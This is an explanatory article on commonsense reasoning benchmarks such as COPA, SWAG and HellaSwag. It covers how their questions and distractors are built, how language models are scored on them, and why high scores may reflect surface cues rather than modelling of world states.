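# Commonsense reasoning benchmarks such as HellaSwag and COPA, and why they do not test knowledge of the current state of the world

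## What the benchmarks ask, how they are scored, and what a world state is

Commonsense reasoning benchmarks are sets of short multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Researchers use them to compare language models with one another and with people. One of the oldest still in use is COPA. In *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, Gordon gives the example of a man who broke his toe. The test-taker has to pick the cause from two options, "He got a hole in his sock" and "He dropped a hammer on his foot."

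HellaSwag, which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues introduced in *HellaSwag* (2019), has longer questions and more answer choices than COPA. In one question, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog, and the dog is running around to avoid a bath. The next sentence begins with "She", and the test-taker picks one of four ways to finish it. The correct ending is "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again". The other three stay on topic and use related words, but people judge them wrong or implausible.

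The text before the answers is called the context, or the premise in COPA. The candidate answers are the options. The label is the option marked as correct, and the wrong options are distractors.

*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines commonsense as implicit knowledge about everyday situations that people share. The COPA question does not mention that hammers are heavy or that a hole in a sock doesn't break bones, but a reader needs knowledge like this to choose the intended answer. Such knowledge can be about objects (a car weighs more than an apple), events (an egg cooks faster than a cake bakes) or people (they tend to be pleased when they get presents). People rarely write these things down because everybody knows them. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that a toothpick is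 a bad tool for putting on eyeshadow. Text rarely mentions this, which is one reason to expect a model that has learned only from text to have trouble.

### Six benchmarks

HellaSwag's direct predecessor is *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), which uses pairs of consecutive video captions. The task is to choose which of four endings completes the second caption. SWAG and HellaSwag both use adversarial filtering, in which many wrong endings are generated by machine and only those that a classifier cannot tell from real ones are kept.

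PIQA tests physical know-how with questions that each give a goal and two solutions. One goal is to separate an egg yolk from the white with an empty water bottle. In the correct solution, a person squeezes the bottle, presses it against the yolk and lets go, so that suction lifts the yolk. In the wrong solution, the person keeps pushing. Crowd workers wrote the questions after glancing at a page from instructables.com, a do-it-yourself site, and wrote each wrong solution as a "trick" that should sound reasonable. In roughly 60% of the questions, changing one or two words turns one solution into the other. People answer about 95% of the questions correctly.

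WinoGrande is based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 pronoun puzzles written by experts. To make a much larger set, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, paid crowd workers to write sentences in near-identical pairs. In one example, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them had less time to get ready for school. The answer is Robert, but replacing "less" with "more" changes it to Samuel. Workers had to build each pair around a word from a random WikiHow article, because without that constraint they kept returning to the same topics. The finished questions have a blank where the older puzzles had a pronoun. A filtering step sometimes removed one sentence of a pair, and about a third of the questions in the filtered set have no twin. Human accuracy is 94%.

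Social IQa deals with motives, feelings and likely next actions. In one question, Alex has spilled the food she just cooked all over the floor, and the options for what she will want to do next are to taste it, mop up or run around in the mess. For *SocialIQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers develop such situations from ATOMIC, a database of 24,000 short events with their causes and effects. Some of the wrong options are workers' correct answers to a different question about the same situation, such as what Alex needed to do beforehand. People score about 84% on the test questions, noticeably lower than on the other two benchmarks.

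| Benchmark | Year | Options | Questions | Source of the text | Chance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 2011 | 2 | 1,000 | Written for the test | 50% |
| SWAG | 2018 | 4 | 113,000 | Video captions, with machine-written distractors | 25% |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | 4 | 70,000 | Video captions and WikiHow articles, with machine-written distractors | 25% |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | 2 | 43,972 (12,282 after filtering) | Crowd workers, using words from WikiHow | 50% |
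| Social IQa | 2019 | 3 | 37,588 | Crowd workers, starting from ATOMIC events | 33.3% |
| PIQA | 2020 | 2 | about 21,000 | Crowd workers, prompted by instructables.com | 50% |

Most of the questions counted in the table are training material, so the large totals are a little misleading. The makers also kept the labels of several test sets private, so researchers usually report results on the public validation set. *WinoWhat* (2025) does this for WinoGrande, whose validation set has 1,267 questions. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) notes that HellaSwag's 10,042 public validation questions commonly serve as the test. The size of the set matters when two models have close scores. At 80% accuracy on 1,267 questions, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so a one-point lead on WinoGrande means very little.

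### Fine-tuned and zero-shot testing

When SWAG and HellaSwag came out, researchers normally fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further on thousands of the benchmark's questions, and then measured its accuracy on the rest. A typical model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. For each HellaSwag question, BERT read the context with each of the four endings in turn and produced a number for each ending. A standard function (the softmax) converted the four numbers into probabilities, and training adjusted the model to raise the probability of the ending labeled correct.

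In zero-shot testing, the model gets no training on the benchmark and relies on what it learned from general text. In few-shot testing, the evaluator puts some solved questions before the new one, without changing the model's parameters. The HellaSwag paper uses "zero-shot" differently, for results on activities and how-to topics that were missing from the training questions. The model had still trained on many other HellaSwag questions.

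Hoffmann and colleagues preferred zero-shot and few-shot tests because a fine-tuned model's score combines the common sense it already had with whatever it learned from the benchmark's training set. In their 2021 results, Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, scored 79.1% zero-shot on HellaSwag and 50.2% on Social IQa. With 64 solved examples in the prompt, it scored 79.3% and 57.5%. The best fine-tuned system, which had trained on six commonsense datasets, beat Gopher's zero-shot score by more than ten points on each of the study's four benchmarks.

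Since then, researchers have largely moved to prompting models without fine-tuning, but they still use the old benchmarks. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) lists HellaSwag among the benchmarks that have been "retrofitted" in this way. HellaSwag's creators never specified how to present its questions to a model that simply continues text, so each team has had to choose its own procedure.

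### Log-likelihood scoring

A language model of the usual kind takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Log-likelihood scoring turns this into a way of answering multiple-choice questions. The evaluator appends an option to the context, runs the model over the result, and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of the option. Let x be the context and y₁, y₂, … yₙ the n tokens of the option y. The total score is the sum of the logarithms:

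total(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The averaged score divides this by the option's length:

average(y | x) = total(y | x) / n

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a score nearer to zero means a more probable option. The evaluator scores every option this way and takes the highest-scoring one as the model's answer.

The two versions can give different results. In an invented example, the context is "Nadia left her ice cream in the sun. It" and the two options are "grew cold" and "melted and dripped onto the floor". Suppose every word is one token and a model assigns the probabilities below (logarithms are natural).

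| Option | Probability of each word in turn | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| grew cold | 0.05, 0.10 | −5.30 | −2.65 |
| melted and dripped onto the floor | 0.30, 0.40, 0.05, 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | −9.13 | −1.52 |

The same model gets the question wrong when options are scored by the total, which favors "grew cold", and right when they are scored by the average, which favors the melting. Each further word multiplies an option's probability by a number below one, so the total puts long options at a disadvantage, however sensible they are. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a technical note from the research group behind a widely used testing program, describes this bias.

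Averaging over tokens has its own problem, according to the same note, because models cut text into tokens differently. Two models could give identical probabilities to every possible sentence and still get different averages because one of them splits "dripped" in two. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes avoids this. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared four versions of the formula on 15 models, and the per-character average gave the best HellaSwag score for all 15. Another of the four versions divides the option's probability in context by its probability after a neutral prompt that contains no question. This helps when the label has unusual wording. For example, "whirlpool bath" is an unlikely phrase anywhere, and without a correction it would lose to "bathtub" for that reason alone.

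The average appears to favour long options, whereas the total favours short ones. Chizhov and colleagues found that on HellaSwag the average tends to rise with an option's length, partly because earlier words make later ones easier to predict. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, got 72% right when the label was the longest option and 59% when it was not.

WinoGrande's format avoids the problem because the evaluator writes each candidate name into the blank and scores the words that come after it, which are the same for both options. Hoffmann and colleagues turned Social IQa's questions into statements for the model to continue ("Jordan felt …") because this gave better results. Choices like this about prompts and formulas have little to do with common sense, but they moved scores by as much as 19% across their benchmarks.

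### Asking for a letter

The other common method is to show the model the context and all the options, each labelled with a letter or number, and ask which label is right. Under log-likelihood scoring, the evaluator instead gives the model the question without the list of answers and scores the probability of each answer separately. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2023) describes this as the traditional practice. Showing the model the whole list lets it compare the options and rule out absurd ones. It also lets the model handle an option such as "none of the above", which makes no sense as a continuation.

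Answering by letter is a separate skill, though, and weak models lack it. Gu and colleagues tried both methods on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The eight weakest of their 15 models did no better than chance when they had to name a letter, but beat chance when the evaluators scored the text of each option. Strong models did better by letter. Llama 3 70B, for example, got 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by option text. On HellaSwag, strong models' letter scores only catch up with their text scores. Gu and colleagues recommend running both methods and reporting the higher score.

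A comparison between two models can depend heavily on the scoring method. In tests by Biderman and colleagues, also on ARC-Challenge, Mistral-7B led Falcon-7B by about ten points when they scored the options' text and by more than 46 points when they asked for letters. One company's letter score therefore can't be meaningfully compared with another company's text score. Evaluators often can't choose the method, because many commercial models are available only through an interface that hides the probabilities, so the model has to write out its answer.

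### What a score is supposed to be evidence of

All these procedures produce a percentage. Whether that percentage reflects common sense is a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to assess "constructs", things like personality that cannot be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to the abilities of language models, such as reasoning, which are also constructs. One check is whether different tests of the same ability rank models similarly. Another is whether their rankings are more similar to one another than to rankings from tests of something else.

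Benchmark makers often don't show that their tests measure what they are meant to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, which found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. Even that count was fairly generous, since it could include a paper that merely suggested its design was closer to what users want. The review mentions commonsense reasoning as a case where it is hard to separate a model's ability to reason from the knowledge it already has. A model that fails the egg question gets the same score whether it could not work out the effect of letting go of the bottle or had never come across the trick.

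Chizhov and colleagues say, roughly, that if HellaSwag works as intended, the model with the highest score has the best commonsense reasoning. This inference could fail because the questions are faulty or give away their answers, in which case better questions would help. It could also fail because the questions, even if flawless, leave out part of the ability, a problem Bean and colleagues list under content validity. One part they may leave out is the handling of world states.

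### World states

A world state is how things stand at a given moment, including where objects are, what condition they are in, who is present, and which changeable facts hold. Most commonsense questions draw instead on general knowledge, such as the fact that water makes dogs wet, which is true at any time. Whether a particular dog is dry is part of the world state, because it can change if somebody empties a bucket of water over the dog.

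There are two kinds of world state. One is a scene state, which is the state of a situation that someone describes or observes. For example, at the start of the HellaSwag paper, Zellers and colleagues write that a reader of the story about the dog and the bucket understands that the dog is "currently dry and not soapy" and does not want a bath. The context never mentions that the dog is dry, so the reader has to infer it, then revise it one sentence later, when the dog is wet and has run off.

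The present state of the world consists of facts about the real world that are true now but can change, such as who Italy's finance minister is or whether the pharmacy on the corner is open. General knowledge cannot settle either question. Someone who knows that pharmacies usually close in the evening can make a decent guess about the second, but the shop may have a night shift this week or may have gone out of business. Doing better than a guess requires recent information or a way to get it.

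Zellers and colleagues had world states in mind for HellaSwag, at least of the first kind. They wrote that people have to look past the wording of its questions and answer them by "modeling world states instead", and suggested that this separates solving the task from solving one particular dataset. Their evidence was a pattern in BERT's mistakes. In a passage about blaming technology for unfinished homework, BERT chose an incoherent ending about a plane, a traffic report and a laptop, apparently because it was full of technological words. This reasonably suggests that BERT was not keeping track of any situation, but it does not show how people succeed. A model is marked correct whenever it gives the right ending the highest score, however it does so, which leaves open whether the test requires it to model a world state at all.

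## How the questions and the wrong answers are made

The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends heavily on its wrong options. If they are absurd or clumsily written, a model can reject them without following the situation. COPA uses wrong options written by hand, whereas SWAG and HellaSwag select theirs through adversarial filtering.

### Writing COPA by hand

Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Bejan and Andrew Gordon published COPA in 2011. Half of its 1,000 questions ask what caused the event in the premise, and the other half ask what resulted from it. According to *UTDHLT* (Goodwin, Rink and colleagues, 2012), the topics came from personal stories on blogs and from the Library of Congress's Thesaurus for Graphic Materials, a list of subject terms for cataloging pictures. COPA's creators picked stories and terms at random, and ended up with questions about umbrellas, earrings, barking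 dogs and lottery wins.

Roemmele and Gordon (2024), in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, describe how to write a question. The writer starts with two events, one of which clearly causes the other. One becomes the premise and the other the correct option. The difficult part is writing the wrong option, which must be linked to the premise in meaning or in time without being an obvious cause or effect of it. In one question, the premise is that a man fell unconscious, and the possible causes are that an assailant struck him on the head or took his wallet. Both could happen in a mugging, but only the blow to the head would explain why he fell unconscious.

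The creators wrote the wrong options this way to defeat "purely associative methods", meaning programs that only check which words tend to appear together. A wrong option didn't have to be impossible. A man who loses his balance on a ladder could conceivably climb up it next, but people easily choose the option in which he falls off.

The language models that Roemmele and Gordon tested were worse at writing such questions than at answering them. They asked eleven models to produce new COPA questions and had people check 300 from each. The best model, Llama 2 70B, answered 97.6% of the original test questions correctly, but only about 46% of the questions it wrote passed the check. A smaller Llama 2 model wrote a question with the premise "We opened the envelope." The correct result was supposed to be finding $1,000 inside, and the wrong one was finding nothing. The checkers rejected this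 question because the premise doesn't favor either result, and the right one depends on what was in the envelope. COPA's rules require one option to be more plausible given the premise alone.

Two people answered each of the original questions, and their answers had to match the writer's. Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012) report in *SemEval-2012 Task 7* a Cohen's kappa of 0.965, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from guessing. The two people disagreed on 26 questions, which the creators replaced with new ones that got perfect agreement. They then shuffled the 1,000 questions and split them into 500 for development and 500 for testing.

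*XCOPA* (Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020), a later version of COPA in 11 other languages, provides an independent check of the labels. One translator per language answered the English questions before translating them. On the 100 questions in the validation set, the translators' majority answer always matched the original label, though at least one translator disagreed with the majority on 16. Two of those 16 depended on cultural knowledge, such as what happens in an American courtroom when a judge pounds the gavel. The other 14 seemed ambiguous to begin with. In one, a detective reveals an anomaly in a case, and the possible results are that he finalizes his theory or that he scraps it. Still, only about 2% of all the translators' answers differed from the majority, so COPA's labels are a good record of what people find plausible.

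### Word association as a baseline

COPA originally had no training set. Its creators expected competitors to find their own source of knowledge about causes and effects, and the obvious place to look was a large collection of text. The first systems used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

PMI(x; y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

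Here p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding each word in a stretch of text, and p(x, y) is the probability of finding both. Suppose "earrings" appears in one stretch of text in 1,000 and "pierced" in one in 2,000. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in about one stretch in 2,000,000. If they appear together in one stretch in 20,000 instead, the ratio of p(x, y) to p(x)p(y) is 100, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. Unrelated words have a PMI of about zero.

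To answer a COPA question, the program computes the PMI between the words of the premise and the words of each option, then picks the option with the stronger association. Goodwin and colleagues used pairs of words instead of single words. In one of their examples, a girl wants to wear earrings, and the possible results are that she gets her ears pierced or gets a tattoo. The strongest link for the first option, between "wear earrings" and "pierced ears", scored −10.9. The strongest link for the tattoo scored −12.8, so the program chose correctly. (The scores are negative because of the loose way the team counted pairs. Only their order matters.)

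This works fairly often, but not reliably. The table gives the accuracy that Gordon and colleagues reported in 2012 for the early systems on the 500 test questions.

| Method | Text used for the counts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PMI of single words | Project Gutenberg books (16 GB) | 58.8% |
| PMI of word pairs | 8.4 million news documents | 61.8% |
| PMI of word pairs, plus three other measures | The same news documents | 63.4% |
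| PMI of single words | About 1 million personal stories from blogs (1.9 GB) | 65.2% |
| PMI of single words | 10.4 million personal stories from blogs (37 GB) | 65.4% |

Gordon, Bejan and Sagae (2011) used the blog stories in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories* and found that this simple statistic beat the other methods they tried. The kind of text mattered more than the amount. The smaller set of blog stories did better than a collection of books eight times its size, presumably because people blog about the sort of everyday events that COPA asks about. Using ten times as many stories added only 0.2 points, or one question out of 500. The standard error at this accuracy is about two points, so the differences among the top few systems mean little.

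The news-based systems were the only entries in a 2012 competition at SemEval, a series of workshops where research teams attempt the same language tasks. Goodwin and colleagues' fuller system also looked at which events tend to follow one another in news reports, how often phrases such as "brought on" link two events, and whether the premise and option are both positive or both negative in tone. These extra measures made no statistically significant difference.

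PMI alone cannot do much better than this, because its formula contains nothing about causes. "Unconscious" and "wallet" can have a high PMI simply because both words appear in reports of muggings. Gordon and colleagues found the results "somewhat discouraging", since people score 99% and random guessing would score 50%. They doubted that text collections would readily provide the knowledge needed. They suggested that, to get closer to human performance, a system might have to treat each premise as a "novel world state" and imagine what could have led to it and what could follow. Their doubts about text were too pessimistic, as Llama 2's score shows.

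In 2019, COPA became one of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests with a public leaderboard. The organizers needed harder tasks because models had overtaken the human score on the previous collection, GLUE. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) describe in *SuperGLUE* how they received about 30 proposals, tried the suitable ones on both people and a BERT-based system, and dropped any that were too easy for the system or too hard for people without extensive training. They also turned 400 of COPA's development questions into a training set and kept the other 100 for validation, so competitors could fine-tune a model on COPA itself instead of having to find causal knowledge elsewhere.

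### SWAG and its machine-written endings

A thousand questions is not many for training a neural network, and writing a hundred thousand by hand would be slow and expensive. People who write wrong answers in bulk also fall into habits, such as favoring certain words or lengths. These habits leave surface cues, which are features of the wording that reveal the label without any reasoning about the scenario. Other datasets already had this problem. On SNLI, a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a program that looked only at words and short phrases got 67% right, against a baseline of 34%.

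For SWAG, Zellers and colleagues therefore took the right endings from existing video captions, and they did not have people write the wrong ones either. One set of captions described YouTube clips of activities such as playing the guitar, and the other described scenes from films. The team took pairs of consecutive captions and split the second caption after its subject. In one example, the context is "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She" and the right ending is the rest of the second caption, "nervously sets her fingers on the keys".

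The wrong endings came from a small language model, an LSTM (a type of neural network that was standard before the transformer), trained on a large collection of books and then on the captions. It generated 1,023 different endings for every context. The team sampled words at random according to their probabilities instead of searching for the most probable sentence, because highly probable sentences would have been easy to tell from real captions. The endings often had the right vocabulary but made little physical sense. In one, a man pouring egg batter into a pan "stirs the dough into a kite".

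Zellers and colleagues then used adversarial filtering to choose among the 1,023 endings. The classifier in this first version combined four simple models, which used the text's length and its probability under the language model, the words regardless of order, short phrases, and the pattern of common words and parts of speech. It picked out the real ending about 60% of the time at the start, and its accuracy was close to chance by the end. The team deliberately limited the classifier to style. They chose not to filter out endings that are silly in any context, such as one in which somebody rides a horse using a hose, though the silliness arguably gives those endings away too.

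Finally, crowd workers looked at each context with six endings, one real and five generated. They rated each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish and chose the best and second best. The real ending was among a worker's top two 73.7% of the time, and in those cases it became the correct answer. If the worker chose a generated ending as the best, the team left it out of the question. This check was needed because workers rated a third of the generated endings as likely. After the first 1,000 questions, though, only one worker checked each context. The whole dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents a question.

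Some of the endings labeled correct in SWAG's training set were written by a machine. When a worker ranked a generated ending first and the real one second, the team added another training question with the generated ending as the correct answer. More than 25,000 of SWAG's 113,000 questions were made this way, none of them in the validation or test sets.

### The filtering loop in HellaSwag

BERT reached 86% on SWAG within months, largely by learning the style of the endings. Zellers and colleagues traced part of the problem to the LSTM that wrote the wrong endings. They repeated the filtering with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the classifier. Its accuracy never fell below about 75%, no matter how many of the LSTM's endings they swapped in, because it mistook too few of them for real ones. When they switched to endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, its accuracy fell below 30%.

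They built HellaSwag with this stronger pair, using GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the classifier. They kept the YouTube captions from the ActivityNet Captions dataset and dropped the films. They also added text from wikiHow, a website of how-to articles on topics from making origami owls to surviving a bank robbery. They took 80,000 passages of up to three sentences from these articles, along with the text that followed each passage.

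The filtering itself works much as it did for SWAG:

1. GPT, after further training on text from the same source, writes many possible endings for each context.
2. Each context starts with a set of these as its wrong endings, nine for a video caption and five for a wikiHow passage. The rest stay in reserve.
3. The program splits the contexts at random, with 80% for training and 20% held out.
4. A fresh copy of BERT-Large trains on the 80%. It sees one real ending and three wrong ones at a time and learns to give the real one the highest score.
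5. BERT then scores the endings of the held-out contexts. Where it gives a wrong ending a lower score than the real one, that wrong ending is too easy. The program replaces some of the easy ones with endings from the reserve that BERT scores higher.
6. The program makes a new random split and repeats steps 3 to 5 until BERT's accuracy stops falling.
7. People check the endings that survive.

Suppose, for example, that BERT gives the real ending of a question a score of 2.0 and gives three wrong endings 0.3, 1.1 and 2.6. The first two are easy to rule out because they score lower than the real ending. The program might replace the 0.3 ending with one from the reserve that scores 2.4. It would keep the 2.6 ending, which already scores higher than the real one.

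The makers used random splits so that the questions would stay difficult however anyone divided them into training and test sets. With a fixed split, the filter might remove only the cues that happened to carry over from that training set to that test set. Starting each round with a fresh copy of BERT ensures that it hasn't already been trained on the held-out questions. Sometimes BERT's training failed and its accuracy stayed at around 25%. The team made no replacements in those rounds, because BERT's low scores for the real endings gave no information about the wrong ones.

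The SWAG paper gives a mathematical definition of what the loop is trying to achieve. Take a dataset D with N questions and a type of classifier f. Remove question i, train the classifier on all the others, and measure its error L on the question it has not seen. Doing this for every question and averaging gives

I(D, f) = (1/N) [L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N]

where Lᵢ is the error on question i. A dataset is adversarial for f if I is high. Nobody can maximize this directly, because new wrong endings for one question also change the training data for all the others, and there is no smooth quantity to adjust. The loop is a practical substitute. It keeps making small replacements that should push the error up.

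### The "Goldilocks zone"

Wrong endings that fool a classifier are only useful if people can still pick out the right one. Otherwise the questions might have no right answer. A longer generated ending is more likely to contradict itself or drift off the subject, which makes it easier for both people and the classifier to reject. For wikiHow, filtering brought BERT's accuracy down to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. Zellers and colleagues chose two-sentence endings.

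The HellaSwag paper describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which most generated endings are nonsense to a person, but the best classifiers of the time couldn't reliably tell them from real ones. One wrong ending to a wikiHow article about driving is advice to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. The advice is ridiculous to a person, but it is fluent, on topic and written in the tone of a how-to article.

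The captions were outside the zone. Their generated endings averaged 13 tokens, compared with 41 for wikiHow, and many of them described reasonable things to happen next. Before any human checking, people answered 93.5% of the wikiHow questions correctly and BERT answered 41.1%. On the captions, BERT scored 25.5%, but people scored only 60%. A low classifier score can therefore mean either that the wrong endings are nonsense the classifier can't detect or that the endings marked wrong are actually plausible.

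The team repaired the captions through several rounds of human checks. As with SWAG, each worker saw the real ending and five generated ones. The team kept the three wrong endings that workers liked least and replaced the other two for the next round. They also tracked each worker's reliability and gave more weight to the more reliable workers. These checks raised human accuracy on the captions to 94%. They also made the questions easier for BERT, though it still scored far below humans.

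Some contexts could not be fixed because workers rejected the real ending, since a true caption can describe an unlikely event. HellaSwag therefore includes only the contexts on which workers were most likely to choose the real ending, 25,000 from the captions and 45,000 from wikiHow. Its correct endings are ones that really came next and that people also expected, and surprising events in the videos were probably left out.

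### The first scores

The table shows the early scores for all three benchmarks. HellaSwag was designed to widen the gap between people and the best model, and it did, from 29 points on SWAG to 48.

| Benchmark | Chance | Best early model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 50% | 65.4% (PMI on blog stories) | 99% |
| SWAG | 25% | 59.2% (ESIM with ELMo) | 88% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 47.3% (BERT-Large) | 95.6% |

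ESIM is a network for comparing two sentences, and ELMo is a language model from shortly before BERT. Together they scored 33.3% on HellaSwag. GPT, which had generated the wrong endings, scored 41.7%. BERT-Large scored higher on the captions (51.7%) than on wikiHow (45.0%), whereas people scored slightly higher on wikiHow.

The human scores on SWAG and HellaSwag come from majority votes among five crowd workers, who answered a sample of the questions, so they don't show what an ordinary person would get. A single worker on SWAG scored 82.8%, below BERT's later 86%. The human scores are also high partly because of how the questions were selected. COPA's creators replaced every question on which their two judges disagreed, and HellaSwag's creators discarded the contexts that caused workers the most trouble. This is reasonable, since a question without an agreed answer is hard to score. But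 it means that the HellaSwag scores of 95.6% for people and 47.3% for BERT come from questions chosen because people agreed about them and BERT got them wrong.

### What the filter selects for

Adversarial filtering optimizes only how difficult the questions are for a particular type of classifier. The program that swaps the endings uses only BERT's scores and a record of which ending is real. It keeps a wrong ending if BERT rates it highly, whatever the reason. The ending might conflict with a fact about the world that BERT hasn't learned, or with something in the context that BERT failed to detect, or it might just contain many words that BERT associates with the topic. The human checks don't separate these cases either, because workers judge whether an ending is plausible, and nobody records what a person would need to know to reject it.

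Zellers and colleagues tested how much the difficulty depended on the classifier by making other versions of the wikiHow questions with weaker filters. BERT-Large scored 63% on questions filtered with BERT-Base, which has about a third as many parameters, compared with about 41% on questions filtered with BERT-Large itself. Filtering with SWAG's four simple style models hardly reduced BERT-Large's accuracy. The contexts and real endings came from the same source in every version, so the difference of more than 20 points between the two BERT filters came from the choice of wrong endings.

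The makers took some encouragement from this experiment, because even a classifier three times the size of the filter had not solved the task. They also pointed out that HellaSwag was hard for every model they tried, which suggests that the filter's effect was not limited to weaknesses specific to BERT. However, every other model in their comparison was weaker than BERT-Large, so the comparison couldn't show how a stronger one would do. Zellers and colleagues' leaderboard lists BERT-Large at 47.3% on May 19, 2019, and RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained and improved version of BERT, at 85.2% on July 25.

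Many of the questions still require common sense about what is happening in the scene. SWAG's makers took 100 questions that the best model had got wrong and asked people why the right ending was better than the model's choice. In just over half of cases, the right ending fitted the situation better. In about 18% the model's choice was oddly worded or ungrammatical, in 14% it was implausible in any situation, and in 12% the two endings seemed equally likely. But the filter did not select for questions that depend on the scene, so a wrong ending with bad grammar could get through just as easily as one that took some thought to rule out. HellaSwag also has ungrammatical wrong endings, including one in which a man "grabs the knife and remove the appliance".

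To make questions that depend on whether an object is wet or dry, for example, the makers could have written pairs of contexts that differ only in that respect and checked that the answer changes. WinoGrande's twin sentences are somewhat similar, although the word that changes can be anything. In SWAG and HellaSwag, by contrast, the correct ending comes from a caption or article written before the question existed, and the filter changes only the wrong endings.

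Zellers and colleagues expected models to solve HellaSwag eventually. Their plan was for researchers to then build another dataset in the same format, using the best generator and classifier available. They considered the underlying task unsolved for as long as this kept working. The plan needs a generator that often writes endings people can see are wrong. GPT did so in 2019, and Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that the future of such benchmarks was tied to progress in text generation. If a generator nearly always wrote a sensible next sentence, the filter would have almost nothing to choose from, since most of the "wrong" endings would be acceptable answers.

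## How models pick the right option without the question

An answer-only test hides the context from a model to check whether it can still tell the right option from the wrong ones. Someone who hasn't read that the man broke his toe cannot know whether the right answer is the hole in his sock or the dropped hammer. A model that sees only the options should likewise score about 50% on COPA and 25% on HellaSwag. If it reliably scores higher, the options themselves probably contain information about the label.

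Researchers run the test in two ways. One is to fine-tune a model on the options and labels of the training questions, which lets it learn whatever separates right options from wrong ones. The other is to use a model without such training and score the options without the context. Hoffmann and colleagues did this by comparing the average log-probability of each option alone, average(y), instead of the normal score, average(y | x), which takes the context x into account. Fine-tuning tends to give higher scores because the model sees many labeled examples.

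A small formula makes it easier to compare benchmarks with different numbers of options. Suppose a model recognizes the label from the options alone in a fraction k of the questions, and guesses among the c options in the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / c

An answer-only score of 60% gives k = 0.2 on a two-option benchmark and k = 0.47 on a four-option one. For real models, questions don't divide neatly into known and unknown, so k is only a rough guide.

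The test doesn't show what kind of information the model used. The model might have noticed a surface cue such as bad grammar, known that an option is false in any context, or worked out from the options what the question probably was. Sometimes the clue is in the format of the test rather than the wording. *ABCD* describes NonsenseQA, in which each question and its four options are strings of random words and the label is picked at random. Several of the thirteen open models tested on it scored above 95% by picking up patterns in the format.

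### Telltale words in COPA

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on COPA's options without the premises. It averaged 59.6% on the test questions, which makes k about 0.19. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from its handler.)

To find out where the extra ten points came from, they counted words in the 500 development questions, which they used for training. They described each word w with three numbers:

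applicability(w) = number of questions in which w appears in one option but not the other

productivity(w) = share of those questions in which the option containing w is correct

coverage(w) = applicability(w) / number of questions

The word "a" appears in exactly one of the two options in 106 of the 500 questions, so its coverage is 21.2%. The option containing it is correct in 61 of those 106, so its productivity is 57.5%. A word that carried no information would have a productivity of about 50%. A productivity well below 50% is just as useful as one well above it, because a model can learn to avoid options containing the word.

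| Word | Applicability | In the correct option | In the wrong option | Productivity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 106 | 61 | 45 | 57.5% | 21.2% |
| the | 85 | 33 | 52 | 38.8% | 17.0% |
| to | 82 | 33 | 49 | 40.2% | 16.4% |
| was | 55 | 34 | 21 | 61.8% | 11.0% |
| in | 47 | 26 | 21 | 55.3% | 9.4% |

None of these words helps much alone. A program that picks the option with "a" when only one option contains it, and otherwise guesses, would get 61 questions right plus about half of the other 394, or 51.6%. An imbalance as large as 61 to 45 would also occur by chance about one time in seven. But a model can combine many weak cues, and RoBERTa's 59.6% comes from test questions it had not trained on. Some of the imbalances must therefore reflect how COPA's creators wrote right and wrong options.

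Kavumba and colleagues then split the 500 test questions into 190 "easy" ones, which the model without premises got right in all three of its runs, and 310 "hard" ones. The split is crude, since a model without any cues would still be right about half the time, and many of its lucky answers could recur from run to run. Even so, a BERT-Large model trained on complete COPA questions scored 83.9% on the easy questions and 71.9% on the hard ones, compared with 75.3% and 69.0% for the best earlier system. Most of BERT's improvement was therefore on questions that a model could answer from the options alone.

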